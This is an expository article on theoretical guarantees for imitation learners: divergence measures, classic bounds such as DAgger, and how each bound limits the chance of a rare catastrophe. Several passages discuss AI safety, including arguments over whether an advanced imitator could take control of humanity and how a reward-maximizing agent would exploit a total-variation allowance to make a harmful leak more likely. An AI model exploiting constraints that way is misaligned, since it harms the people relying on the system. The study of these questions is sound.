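# Formal guarantees for imitation learners that match a demonstrator's distribution

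## What it means to match a demonstrator's distribution

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act in a demonstrator's place by observing how the demonstrator acts. The demonstrator, which much of the literature calls the "expert", is usually a person and sometimes another program. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, robots and video games. In their theoretical study *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also count text generation among its uses, since a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text that a human wrote.

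Since about 2010, theorists have proved bounds on how far an imitator's behavior can stray from the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator almost never causes a catastrophe, one would expect an imitator that behaves almost exactly like it to almost never cause one either. Whether that follows depends on what "behaves almost exactly like" means, and theorists have defined it in several ways.

### The mail assistant

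*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) mentions a sales representative at a software company who e-mails potential clients. Its definitions also fit a similar case well, an assistant that answers a company's mail in place of an employee. Each reply the assistant sends is an action, and whatever comes back (an answer, a complaint, a new inquiry) is an observation. The history $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$.

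A policy gives the probability of each possible action after every history. It uses probabilities because people are inconsistent. The employee might answer the same message with a discount one day and hold firm on another. The environment gives the probability of each possible observation, given the history and the reply just sent. Here it represents the clients and everything that influences them. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps under consideration. At forty replies a day and 250 working days, one year of this job has a horizon of 10,000.

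Put a policy into an environment and every possible course of events $\tau$ gets a probability. Together these probabilities are the trajectory distribution. For the employee, with policy $\pi^D$ and environment $\mu$, it is

$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi^{D}(a_t\mid h_t)\;\mu(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

Replacing $\pi^D$ with the assistant's policy $\pi^I$ in the product gives the assistant's distribution, $Q$. (Many papers use states instead of histories. Cohen and colleagues point out that the whole history can serve as the state, so no generality is lost.) The environment's factors are the same in $P$ and $Q$, so they cancel in the ratio $P/Q$. The assistant therefore needs a model of the employee but not of the clients.

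The simplest way to get such a model is behavior cloning, which uses the archive of sent mail to fit a policy that predicts each reply from what came before. The usual training objective is the log loss, $-\log \pi^I(a_t\mid h_t)$, which is large when the assistant gave a low probability to what the employee wrote.

### One reply and ten thousand replies

The assistant's distribution over single replies can be nearly the same as the employee's even though their distributions over a year of replies hardly overlap. Suppose that, given any history, the assistant has a one in a thousand chance of writing something the employee would never write. If these slips are independent and the assistant writes 10,000 replies a year, the chance of a whole year without one is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about one in 22,000.

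Differences also add up when no single reply looks odd. Suppose the employee offers a phone call in half of her replies and the assistant does so in 60%. Nobody would notice this from one message. But if an auditor receives a hundred replies, all from one of the two with even odds as to which, he can identify the writer about 84% of the time by counting the offers. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, encountered this problem when designing an imitator that halts once its training no longer justifies continuing. A test for open disagreement at a single step is too coarse for policies that choose at random, so their imitator keeps a running total of small differences and stops when the total gets too large.

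Both calculations treat the replies as independent, but in real mail each reply can affect later ones. If the assistant promises a refund that the company does not give, and the client quotes the promise in the next message, the assistant faces a history unlike anything in the archive, because the employee never made such a promise. Its next reply is then more likely to be wrong as well. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this compounding of errors to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

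One inequality holds without any independence. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Imagine the employee and the assistant working side by side on the same incoming mail, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. Until they first disagree they share one history, and it is a history of the kind the employee produces. So the chance that a first disagreement falls at step $t$ is at most the average total variation between the two policies on the employee's own histories. Adding up the steps gives

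$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^D(\cdot\mid h_t),\,\pi^I(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\big].$$

With an average of 0.001 per reply, the right-hand side reaches 1 after a thousand replies, or five weeks of work, and from then on the bound rules nothing out. Even before that, it limits only the chance that events take a different course, not how bad that course is.

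In problems with continuous actions, such as steering, the learner is slightly wrong at every step, so an analysis can't depend on when it makes its first mistake. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates the error on the expert's states from the error that builds up when the learner runs by itself, and describes systems in which the second is exponentially larger.

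Another reason to prefer whole trajectories is that the distance between $P$ and $Q$ does not depend on what counts as a step. If each fragment of a word is a step, as in a language model, the horizon goes up a few hundredfold and the error per step shrinks, but $P$ and $Q$ are still the same distributions over the same mail.

### Five measures of the gap

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten ways of measuring how far apart two probability distributions are. Theorems about imitators mostly rely on four of them, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be taken in two directions. The phone-call habit is a convenient test case because each reply is like a coin flip that comes up "call" with probability 0.5 for the employee and 0.6 for the assistant. The last column assumes a hundred independent replies.

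| Measure | Formula | Range | One reply | 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ | $\tfrac12\sum_\tau \lvert P(\tau)-Q(\tau)\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\parallel Q)$ | $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$ | 0 to ∞ | 0.0204 | 2.04 |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\parallel P)$ | $\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}$ | 0 to ∞ | 0.0201 | 2.01 |
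| Squared Hellinger, $D_H^2(P,Q)$ | $\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2$ | 0 to 2 | 0.0101 | 0.80 |
| Chi-squared, $\chi^2(Q\parallel P)$ | $\sum_\tau\frac{(Q(\tau)-P(\tau))^2}{P(\tau)}$ | 0 to ∞ | 0.0400 | 49.5 |

The forward KL for one reply is $0.5\log(0.5/0.6)+0.5\log(0.5/0.4)\approx 0.0204$ nats. KL adds over independent replies, so it is 2.04 for a hundred. For the Hellinger distance, $1-\tfrac12 D_H^2$ multiplies over replies. It is 0.99494 for one reply and about 0.602 for a hundred, which gives a squared distance of $2(1-0.602)\approx 0.80$. Chi-squared grows fastest, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies and $1.04^{100}$ is about 50. Total variation follows no such rule and has to be computed from the two binomial distributions.

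As the table suggests, squared Hellinger is never larger than KL, and KL is never larger than chi-squared (*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification*, 2016). A bound on chi-squared is therefore the strongest of the three and usually the hardest to get.

Some authors define total variation as twice the quantity above, and some halve the squared Hellinger distance. Gibbs and Su warn that the order of the arguments in chi-squared also varies. Foster and colleagues use the Hellinger formula in the table, without the factor of one half.

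The two directions of KL have similar values here only because both coins are nearly fair. They can differ greatly when one party does something that the other practically never does. If the employee occasionally answers in Portuguese and the assistant gives Portuguese probability zero, the forward KL is infinite. If the assistant occasionally mails out the client list, which the employee would never do, the reverse KL is infinite, while the forward KL can stay small.

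The directions also differ in whose histories they average over. Because the environment cancels from $P/Q$, the forward KL between trajectory distributions splits into a sum over steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\parallel Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^D(\cdot\mid h_t)\parallel\pi^I(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The forward KL averages over the employee's histories, which are in the archive. The expected log loss equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on how unpredictable the employee is, so lowering the assistant's log loss on typical mail lowers its forward KL by the same amount. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) states a version of this identity for learners that may be unable to represent the demonstrator exactly. The reverse KL splits in the same way, but it averages over the assistant's histories. Estimating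 it requires letting the assistant write and then working out how likely the employee would have been to write the same thing, which no archive records. The standard training method is therefore the easier one and lowers the forward KL, while the reverse KL, which is sensitive to the leaked client list, is harder to work with.

### How to read a guarantee

A theorem about an imitator has three parts: its assumptions, the quantity it bounds, and a consequence for events in the world. These parts are easy to confuse, so it helps to keep them separate when reading the theorems below.

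The most common assumption is realizability, which means that the demonstrator's exact policy is among those the learner can represent. Cohen and colleagues describe it as requiring that the imitator "can conceive of the demonstrator", and they acknowledge that this is infeasible in many contexts. No program has an exact copy of the employee among its candidate models. A later section covers what happens when realizability fails.

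Another assumption is that the learner can restart. According to Cohen and colleagues, all formal work before theirs supposed that the learner goes through many separate episodes of the same kind, and that damage in one does not carry over to the next. With mail, one could call each exchange with a new client an episode, and then the archive holds thousands of short, nearly independent trajectories. But a client list leaked in one exchange damages all the others, and a ruined reputation carries over to the next inquiry. If the episode has to be the whole year, the archive holds only a few trajectories, and a theorem that needs thousands is of little use.

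Many theorems also assume a bounded loss. Foster and colleagues, for instance, assume the total reward over a trajectory lies between 0 and some number $R$. Cohen and colleagues object that this misses how people treat risk. We tolerate events that have a one-in-ten chance but try hard to keep the probability of devastating ones far below 1%, so a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. A bounded loss cannot reflect this because it caps the harm of the rare event.

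Some assumptions are easier to miss. The environment has to stay as it was during the demonstrations. Goel and colleagues note that even modest changes in its dynamics can make the classical guarantees vacuous, and a company changes the dynamics when it revises its refund rules or starts selling in another country. The environment must also respond to the imitator's actions as it would to the demonstrator's, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Clients break that condition if they find out that a program is writing to them and start testing what they can talk it into, even if every reply is one the employee might have sent.

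Some theorems bound the error per step, some bound the distance between $P$ and $Q$, and many bound only the gap in expected reward. If the reward has range $R$, two distributions with total variation distance $\delta$ differ by at most $R\delta$ in expected reward, so a bound on the distance also bounds the reward gap. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives sharper versions using the squared Hellinger distance, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) calls imitation learning essentially equivalent, in the worst case, to learning the expert's trajectory distribution in Hellinger distance. A small gap in one particular reward does not imply that the distributions are close, because the assistant could earn about the same revenue by quite different means.

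Cohen and colleagues describe the purpose of imitation learning as getting "events to unfold similarly", and for safety the event of interest is a set $B$ of trajectories that contain a catastrophe. None of the five measures accounts for what the outcomes are. A total variation of 0.69 that comes entirely from harmless offers of a phone call is therefore less dangerous than one of 0.001 that comes entirely from leaks of the client list. So a bound on the distance always has to be converted into a bound on $Q(B)$, given that $P(B)$ is tiny, and some measures give much better bounds than others.

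### Copying behavior and pursuing goals

An assistant could also study the archive to infer the employee's goal, such as satisfied clients or signed contracts, and then pursue it. This differs from strict imitation, which reproduces her bad habits along with her good ones. Theorists usually don't assume that the demonstrator is competent. An assistant that pursues signed contracts may find a message that works better than any the employee sent, possibly because it is a lie she would not have told.

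Imitation and goal inference overlap. In inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for goal inference, the learner looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior is optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a common variant in which the policy also earns a bonus for randomness, and prove that with unlimited data it is equivalent to maximum-likelihood fitting of the policies that such rewards induce. Used this way, an inferred reward is another way to specify an imitator, and the forward KL over trajectories remains the natural measure. Problems arise when someone optimizes the inferred reward harder than the demonstrator did.

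People concerned with AI safety are particularly interested in strict imitation because they fear capable systems that pursue slightly wrong goals, and humans have so far not destroyed themselves. The idea is already in use. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe current cutting-edge language models as reward-seeking agents that developers keep close, in KL divergence, to a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the imitation of humans against arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would endanger humanity. They also argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction, so a program that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart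 from a person.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger, one of the writers Cohen and Hutter answer, argues that a flexible learner will approximate the planning behind human decisions without getting it exactly right. It might, for example, drop the limit on how far ahead a human plans and become a dangerous planner. A bound on the trajectory distribution would address this concern without anyone inspecting the imitator, because it limits the probability of events whatever mechanism picks the actions. But the bound applies only to a learner that meets the theorem's assumptions, and Krueger doubts the premise Cohen and Hutter rely on, that an advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well.

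## 2010 to 2015: the first guarantees, for bounded losses and repeated episodes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Statisticians have long had a formula for how many training examples it needs to push its error rate below a chosen level, provided the training examples and later test cases come from the same source. Copying a demonstrator resembles classification, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label, except that once the classifier takes over, its own choices affect which situations it meets next. In 2010 two pairs of researchers, working concurrently, calculated how much of the classifier's guarantee still holds in this setting. Theorists call this kind of argument a reduction because it turns a new problem into one they can already solve.

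### One classifier per step

In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire consider a learner that watches many independent trajectories of $H$ steps. Because the trajectories are independent, the data from any given step form an ordinary classification problem. The learner trains one classifier for each step and uses them in sequence as its policy. It never sees the reward, and the theorem assumes only that the reward at each step is between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$.

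Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate, the probability that the classifier's choice differs from the demonstrator's in a situation the demonstrator has produced. If every one of the $H$ classifiers has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the expected total reward $V$ satisfies

$$V(\pi^I)\;\ge\;V(\pi^D)-2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2R_{\max}.$$

The square root arises because the demonstrator may act at random while the classifier is deterministic. Some of the classifier's errors come from situations it has misjudged, and others from situations where the demonstrator usually takes the predicted action but occasionally takes another. Syed and Schapire separate the two with a threshold $\varepsilon_1$. A situation is good if the demonstrator takes the predicted action there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1$, and bad otherwise. Bad situations can make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$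 of the total, or the error rate would exceed $\varepsilon$. Good situations reduce the learner's return by at most $\varepsilon_1H^2R_{\max}$ and bad ones by at most $(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1)H^2R_{\max}$. The sum of these bounds is smallest at $\varepsilon_1=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The total reward of a trajectory is at most $HR_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4H^2)$. For a thousand steps, that means fewer than one error in four million.

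Their other theorem replaces the loss term with $4\varepsilon H^3R_{\max}+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. A nearly optimal demonstrator who still acts at random must be choosing among actions that are about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the imitator settles on. Halving the error rate now halves the first term, whereas the square-root term halves only when the error rate falls to a quarter. Because of the extra factor of $H$, this bound is also uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4H^2)$.

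### The quadratic bound

With a demonstrator who never acts at random, the square root disappears. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. In terms of expected total cost $J$, with each step costing between 0 and 1, it reads

$$J(\pi^I)\;\le\;J(\pi^D)+H^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate averaged over the $H$ steps.

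The side-by-side argument from the previous section gives the proof. When the employee is predictable, the total variation at each step equals the assistant's error rate at that step, so the probability that the two ever diverge is at most $H\varepsilon$. If they diverge, the assistant's loss is at most 1 at each of the $H$ steps, so its expected extra loss is at most $H\varepsilon \times H = H^2\varepsilon$.

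At an error rate of 0.001 and a horizon of 1,000, this bound is $1000^2\times0.001=1000$. That is the largest possible total cost, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and neither does the total variation bound at these values. Lowering the bound to 1% of the maximum would require an error rate of one in 100,000.

The bound is too pessimistic for many learners. If the assistant errs with probability 0.001 at every step and cannot recover after its first error, a formula in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives an expected loss of about 368 out of 1,000. But the theorem has to cover every learner whose *average* error is 0.001. One such learner always gets the first message wrong but would handle the other 999 perfectly if the first were right. If the first mistake can't be repaired, this learner loses all 1,000.

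Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem on which a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ suffers a loss of order $H^2\varepsilon$. This is weaker evidence against behavior cloning than it sounds. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, cloning solves that very problem perfectly after seeing one trajectory, so the example shows what a given error rate can cost without showing that a sensible learner would end up with it. The same paper supplies the missing half. For $N$ demonstrated trajectories and $|\mathcal S|$ possible states, every learner has some problem on which it loses on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. (Foster and colleagues reopened the question of the horizon in 2024, under different assumptions.)

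### When the demonstrator could repair the damage

The worst case above supposes that one mistake ruins everything after it, which is often false. Suppose the employee took back the keyboard right after a wrong reply. How much more would the rest of the year cost than if she had written that reply herself? Call the largest possible answer $u$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that

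$$J(\pi^I)\;\le\;J(\pi^D)+uH\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate on the situations that the *imitator* produces.

The proof uses a series of policies in which the assistant writes the first $t$ replies and the employee writes the rest. At $t=0$ the employee writes every reply, and at $t=H$ the assistant does. Neighboring policies differ only in who writes one reply. Their costs are equal if the assistant and the employee would write the same thing there, and otherwise differ by at most $u$. Summing the $H$ differences bounds the extra cost by $uH\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate. With $u=5$, a thousand steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 5 instead of 1,000.

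For safety, the bound is weak because $u$ must account for the worst action available in every situation the imitator can reach, including actions it would almost never take. The linear guarantee is therefore available mainly where no single action is catastrophic. An employee can correct a mistaken refund offer with an apologetic follow-up, but nothing they write can bring back a leaked client list. If the assistant can reach even one situation in which a single message would do lasting damage, $u$ may be close to $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

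The other difficulty is that nobody can measure $\varepsilon'$ from an archive, since it contains only situations the demonstrator encountered. Ross and Bagnell proposed two training schemes to get around this. In forward training, the learner fits a separate policy for each step, using the situations that its policies for the earlier steps produce, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation. A horizon of 1,000 steps requires training 1,000 policies in sequence, and training cannot stop partway. The other scheme, SMILe, starts with the demonstrator fully in control and gradually shifts probability to learned policies. It ends with a random mixture of policies, some worse than others.

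### DAgger

Ross and colleagues wanted one fixed policy with the linear guarantee. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The demonstrator acts, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded trajectories.
2. The learned policy acts in the environment. The demonstrator may take some of the steps in early rounds.
3. The demonstrator goes through the situations that came up and gives the action she would have taken in each.
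4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains, and goes back to step 2.

After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation.

The guarantee relies on a result from online learning, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses a policy before its loss is known. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data collected so far has this property if the training loss is bounded and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum). In DAgger, the loss in each round is measured on the situations that the current policy produced. So if the average loss over the rounds is low, at least one policy must have a low error on its own situations, and that error is the $\varepsilon'$ of the linear bound.

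Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the loss of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds. If the training loss is at least as large as the plain error rate and $N$ is of order $uH$, up to logarithmic factors, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^I)\;\le\;J(\pi^D)+uH\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

The theorem doesn't require the learner to be able to represent the demonstrator exactly, but if no policy in the learner's class copies the demonstrator well, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the bound is weak. The figure for $N$ assumes unlimited trajectories in each round. With only a few per round, the theorem requires on the order of $u^2H^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For $u=5$ and $H=1000$ that is tens of millions of rounds, though the paper suggests that a sharper analysis might reduce $H^2$ to $H$.

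Cohen and colleagues, reviewing this literature, say that DAgger needs no assumption about recovery. That holds when the training loss is at least as large as the cost of interest at every step, since the total cost is then at most $H\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. For any other cost, the bound still depends on $u$. This fits a result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, where querying the demonstrator during $N$ episodes does not improve the worst case over passive cloning, because in situations absent from training the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads.

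The table gives each theorem's bound on the extra loss at an error rate of 0.001 and a horizon of 1,000. Rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, so the loss can't exceed 1,000.

| Result | Extra loss at most | At 0.001 and 1,000 steps | Whose situations the error rate refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire, any demonstrator | $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}H^2$ | 63,246 | demonstrator's |
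| Syed and Schapire, optimal demonstrator | $4\varepsilon H^3$ | 4,000,000 | demonstrator's |
| Ross and Bagnell, plain cloning | $H^2\varepsilon$ | 1,000 | demonstrator's |
| Ross and colleagues, with $u=5$ | $uH\varepsilon'$ | 5 | imitator's |

### Fresh starts and predictable demonstrators

DAgger lets an imitator make mistakes during training so that it can learn to recover from them. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game that put the kart back in the middle of the track whenever it fell off. The theorem covers the final policy and puts no limit on what the earlier policies do. An assistant trained this way on real clients would send them bad emails for many rounds, and the employee's corrections would arrive only after the clients had read the emails.

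A simulator would avoid that. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, by Judah, Fern and Dietterich, assumes one, partly because DAgger and its predecessors query the demonstrator so often that they become impractical with a human. Its learner explores in simulation and asks only about situations where the answer would teach it something. Cohen and colleagues estimate that passive learning needs roughly $H^3/r$ answers and this method roughly $H\log(H^3/r)$, where $r$ is the acceptable loss. For $H=1000$ and $r=10$, that is a hundred million answers against about 18,000, leaving out constants. This reduction assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly and that the simulator is faithful. Cohen and colleagues doubt that any simulation could capture the varied needs of real clients, and they later built an imitator that needs neither a simulator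 nor a restart.

Most of these theorems also need a demonstrator who is nearly predictable. If an employee offers a phone call in a random half of her replies, even the best classifier has an error rate of one half on that choice, and every bound in the table is vacuous or nearly so. DAgger doesn't formally exclude her, but $\varepsilon_N$ would also be at least one half. The quadratic bound still holds if the error rate is replaced with the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities. However, this requires more data, because learning a distribution over $|\mathcal A|$ actions from $N$ examples leaves an error of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|/N}$, compared with $1/N$ for a predictable demonstrator. For an assistant that writes free text, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible replies.

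### A nuisance and a disaster at the same price

These bounds hold for every cost function within the permitted range, including one that is nonzero only for disasters. The problem that Cohen and colleagues object to comes from the range itself. Suppose the cost of a year of mail lies between 0 and 1, and a duplicated newsletter and a leaked client list each cost the full 1. Raising the chance of the newsletter from 1% to 2% then adds 0.01 to the expected cost, and raising the chance of the leak from one in a billion to 1% adds 0.009999999. A guarantee that allows an extra cost of 0.01 permits either increase.

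If a leak is as bad as a million newsletters, its loss is still 1, the maximum, and the loss from each newsletter drops to a millionth. An allowance of 0.01 then equals the loss from 10,000 newsletters, and the learner needs an error rate a million times lower to get back to the old allowance, measured in newsletters. If there is no limit to how bad the worst event can be, no positive error rate is low enough. Cohen and colleagues add that a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something, which a capped loss cannot represent.

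We can also ignore costs and bound the probability of disaster directly. By the side-by-side argument, the imitator's chance of disaster is at most the demonstrator's plus $H\varepsilon$. Keeping $H\varepsilon$ to one in a billion over a thousand steps requires an error rate of one in a trillion. According to Judah and colleagues, ordinary passive classification needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, so the learner would need about a trillion of the employee's replies, and she writes 10,000 a year.

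## What a bound on each divergence says about a rare catastrophe

The trillion-reply estimate relies on the side-by-side argument, which adds the imitator's full error allowance to the demonstrator's own chance of disaster. Other measures of distance give very different limits, even when the numerical bound is the same. To compare them, let the catastrophe $B$ be a leak of the client list. Over a year, the employee causes it with probability $p=P(B)$ and the assistant with probability $q=Q(B)$. We can then ask how large $q$ can be when a theorem bounds the distance between $P$ and $Q$.

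### From whole trajectories to one event

Imagine an observer who never reads the mail and learns only whether the list leaked that year. For her, a year has one of two outcomes. Lumping trajectories together like this can't raise any of the measures in the first section's table, because it only removes ways of telling $P$ and $Q$ apart. With KL, an exact identity shows how much disappears. Write $P_B$ and $Q_B$ for the two distributions among leak years, and $P_{\bar B}$ and $Q_{\bar B}$ for the distributions among all other years. Then

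$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\parallel P)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_B\parallel P_B)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\bar B}\parallel P_{\bar B}).$$

The last two terms are never negative, so dropping them leaves an inequality that involves only $p$, $q$ and the bound. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the version for forward KL. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the corresponding results for chi-squared and squared Hellinger. The inequality for total variation needs no proof, because total variation is already the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event.

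The resulting limits on $q$ are the tightest that can be derived from the distance alone. Suppose the leak depends only on the first reply of the year, and the assistant copies the employee perfectly except that it changes the probability that this reply causes a leak. The two then behave identically among leak years, and also among years without a leak, so the dropped terms are zero.

The table applies each inequality to an employee who would leak the list once in a billion years, and to one who would leak it once in a billion billion years. The last row instead assumes that no trajectory is more than 100 times as probable under the assistant as under the employee.

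| What the theorem guarantees | Resulting condition on $p$ and $q$ | Largest $q$ for $p=10^{-9}$ | Largest $q$ for $p=10^{-18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ 0.01 | $q-p\le 0.01$ | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Forward KL ≤ 0.01 | $p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le 0.01$ | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
| Squared Hellinger ≤ 0.01 | $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2+(\sqrt{1-p}-\sqrt{1-q})^2\le 0.01$ | 0.00998 | 0.00998 |
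| Reverse KL ≤ 0.01 | $q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le 0.01$ | 0.000795 | 0.000309 |
| Chi-squared of $Q$ from $P$ ≤ 0.01 | $\frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le 0.01$ | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-10}$ |
| $Q(\tau)/P(\tau)\le 100$ for every $\tau$ | $q\le 100\,p$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-16}$ |

With total variation, forward KL or squared Hellinger, the bound allows the assistant to leak the list about once a century, whether the employee would leak it once in a billion years or never. To limit the chance of a leak to one in a million, the bound itself has to be about one in a million. For squared Hellinger, which Foster and colleagues bound for ordinary cloning, that takes far more demonstrations than a bound of 0.01, as a later section shows.

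A chi-squared bound does much better, since its limit on $q$ shrinks with the square root of $p$. When $p$ is one in a billion, a bound of 0.001 keeps $q$ to about one in a million. A bounded likelihood ratio is better still, because its limit on $q$ is proportional to $p$.

### Why reverse KL helps only a little

Reverse KL does take $p$ into account, but weakly. When $q$ is small and $p$ is much smaller, the condition in the table is close to

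$$q\Big(\log\frac qp-1\Big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the bound. The bracket works like a price, in nats, for each unit of probability that the assistant puts on the leak. At $p=10^{-9}$ the price is about 12.6, and 0.01 divided by 12.6 gives the 0.000795 in the table. Since $p$ appears inside a logarithm, making the employee a thousand times more careful adds only 6.9 to the price, however careful she was before. At $p=10^{-18}$ the price is 32.4. A billionfold improvement in her record has cut the assistant's limit by a factor of 2.6. For very small $p$ the price is roughly $\log(1/p)$, so the limit on $q$ falls like $\varepsilon/\log(1/p)$.

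If the demonstrator's probability of leaking the list in a given year is $p=10^{-9}$, a reverse KL bound of 1 nat allows the assistant's probability $q$ to reach 0.059, or about one leak every seventeen years. A forward KL bound of 1 nat allows 0.63, and a chi-squared bound of 1 allows 0.00003. A reverse KL bound of 20.7 nats, which is $\log(10^9)$, allows the assistant to leak the list with certainty.

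The exception is an employee who would never do it. If $p$ is exactly zero, any finite reverse KL forces $q$ to be zero too. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason to prefer KL to total variation for keeping a policy near a trusted one. But a person's probability of doing something may never be exactly zero. If it is one in a billion, perhaps because she might click the wrong attachment, the guarantee weakens from "never" to the figures in the table.

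When a learner only tries to predict, nothing pushes its errors toward the client list in particular, and most of them will be in wording, so worst cases like these may look contrived. But the same paper proves that if a reward-maximizing agent only has to stay within a given total variation of a trusted policy, the only actions that become more probable are the ones that maximize its reward. If leaking the list earned the highest reward, the agent would use the entire 1% of total variation it is allowed to make the leak more probable.

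### The two directions of KL

Cohen and colleagues suggest reading KL as evidence. Suppose an auditor knows both the assistant's and the employee's policies and wants to work out which of them wrote this year's mail. Reverse KL is the evidence, in nats, that she can expect to collect for the assistant if the assistant wrote it, and forward KL is the evidence she can expect to collect for the employee if the employee did.

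Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance per year of leaking the list, the employee has a one in a billion chance, and they are otherwise identical. If the assistant is writing, the auditor sometimes sees a leak, which is almost conclusive evidence that the writer is the assistant, and the reverse KL is 0.151. If the employee is writing, she sees a year without a leak, which tells her almost nothing, and the forward KL is 0.010. Now suppose instead that the employee warns a client about a security flaw in one year out of a hundred, and the assistant practically never does. Then the forward KL is 0.151 and the reverse KL is 0.010. Forward KL penalizes an imitator for missing what the demonstrator does. Reverse KL penalizes it for doing what the demonstrator does not, so reverse KL is the one to bound for a catastrophe that the demonstrator avoids.

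Small KL divergences in the two directions don't combine into a bound. Suppose the employee would never leak the list and the assistant leaks it with probability 0.005. The forward KL is then about 0.005. A second program that copies the assistant exactly has zero KL from the assistant but infinite KL from the employee. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that KL has no triangle inequality. This matters when developers keep an optimizer close to a learned imitator, because that may not limit how far the optimizer is from the employee.

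### What an archive can measure

Log loss on the archive estimates the forward KL plus the entropy of the employee's replies, which nobody knows. Developers can therefore tell which of two assistants has the lower forward KL, but not how low it is. If the better assistant has a log loss of 200 nats per reply, the employee's entropy could be 200 nats, which would make the forward KL zero, or 199 nats, which would make it 1 nat.

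Computing reverse KL requires the probability that the employee would have written what the assistant wrote. She can say that she would never send a certain draft, but not whether she would send it once in a million years or once in a billion. Because $p$ enters through a logarithm, a rough estimate would be enough, but an archive of her mail can't provide even that for something that has not happened. After $n$ independent years without a leak, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a leak probability of up to about $3/n$ per year (for ten years, the exact limit is 0.26).

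Forward KL also makes a learner slow to discard a dangerous model of the employee. If one model gives the leak a 1% chance per year and another gives it zero, each year without a leak multiplies the odds of the first model against the second by 0.99. After a hundred such years, the odds are still 37% of their starting value.

Arbital, a website where several alignment researchers wrote explanatory articles, discussed the trade-off in terms of training methods. Its article *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to score an imitator on a set of questions with human answers. One is the log probability that the imitator gave to the human's actual answer, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The other uses a second program, a distinguisher, that predicts whether a human or the imitator produced a given answer.

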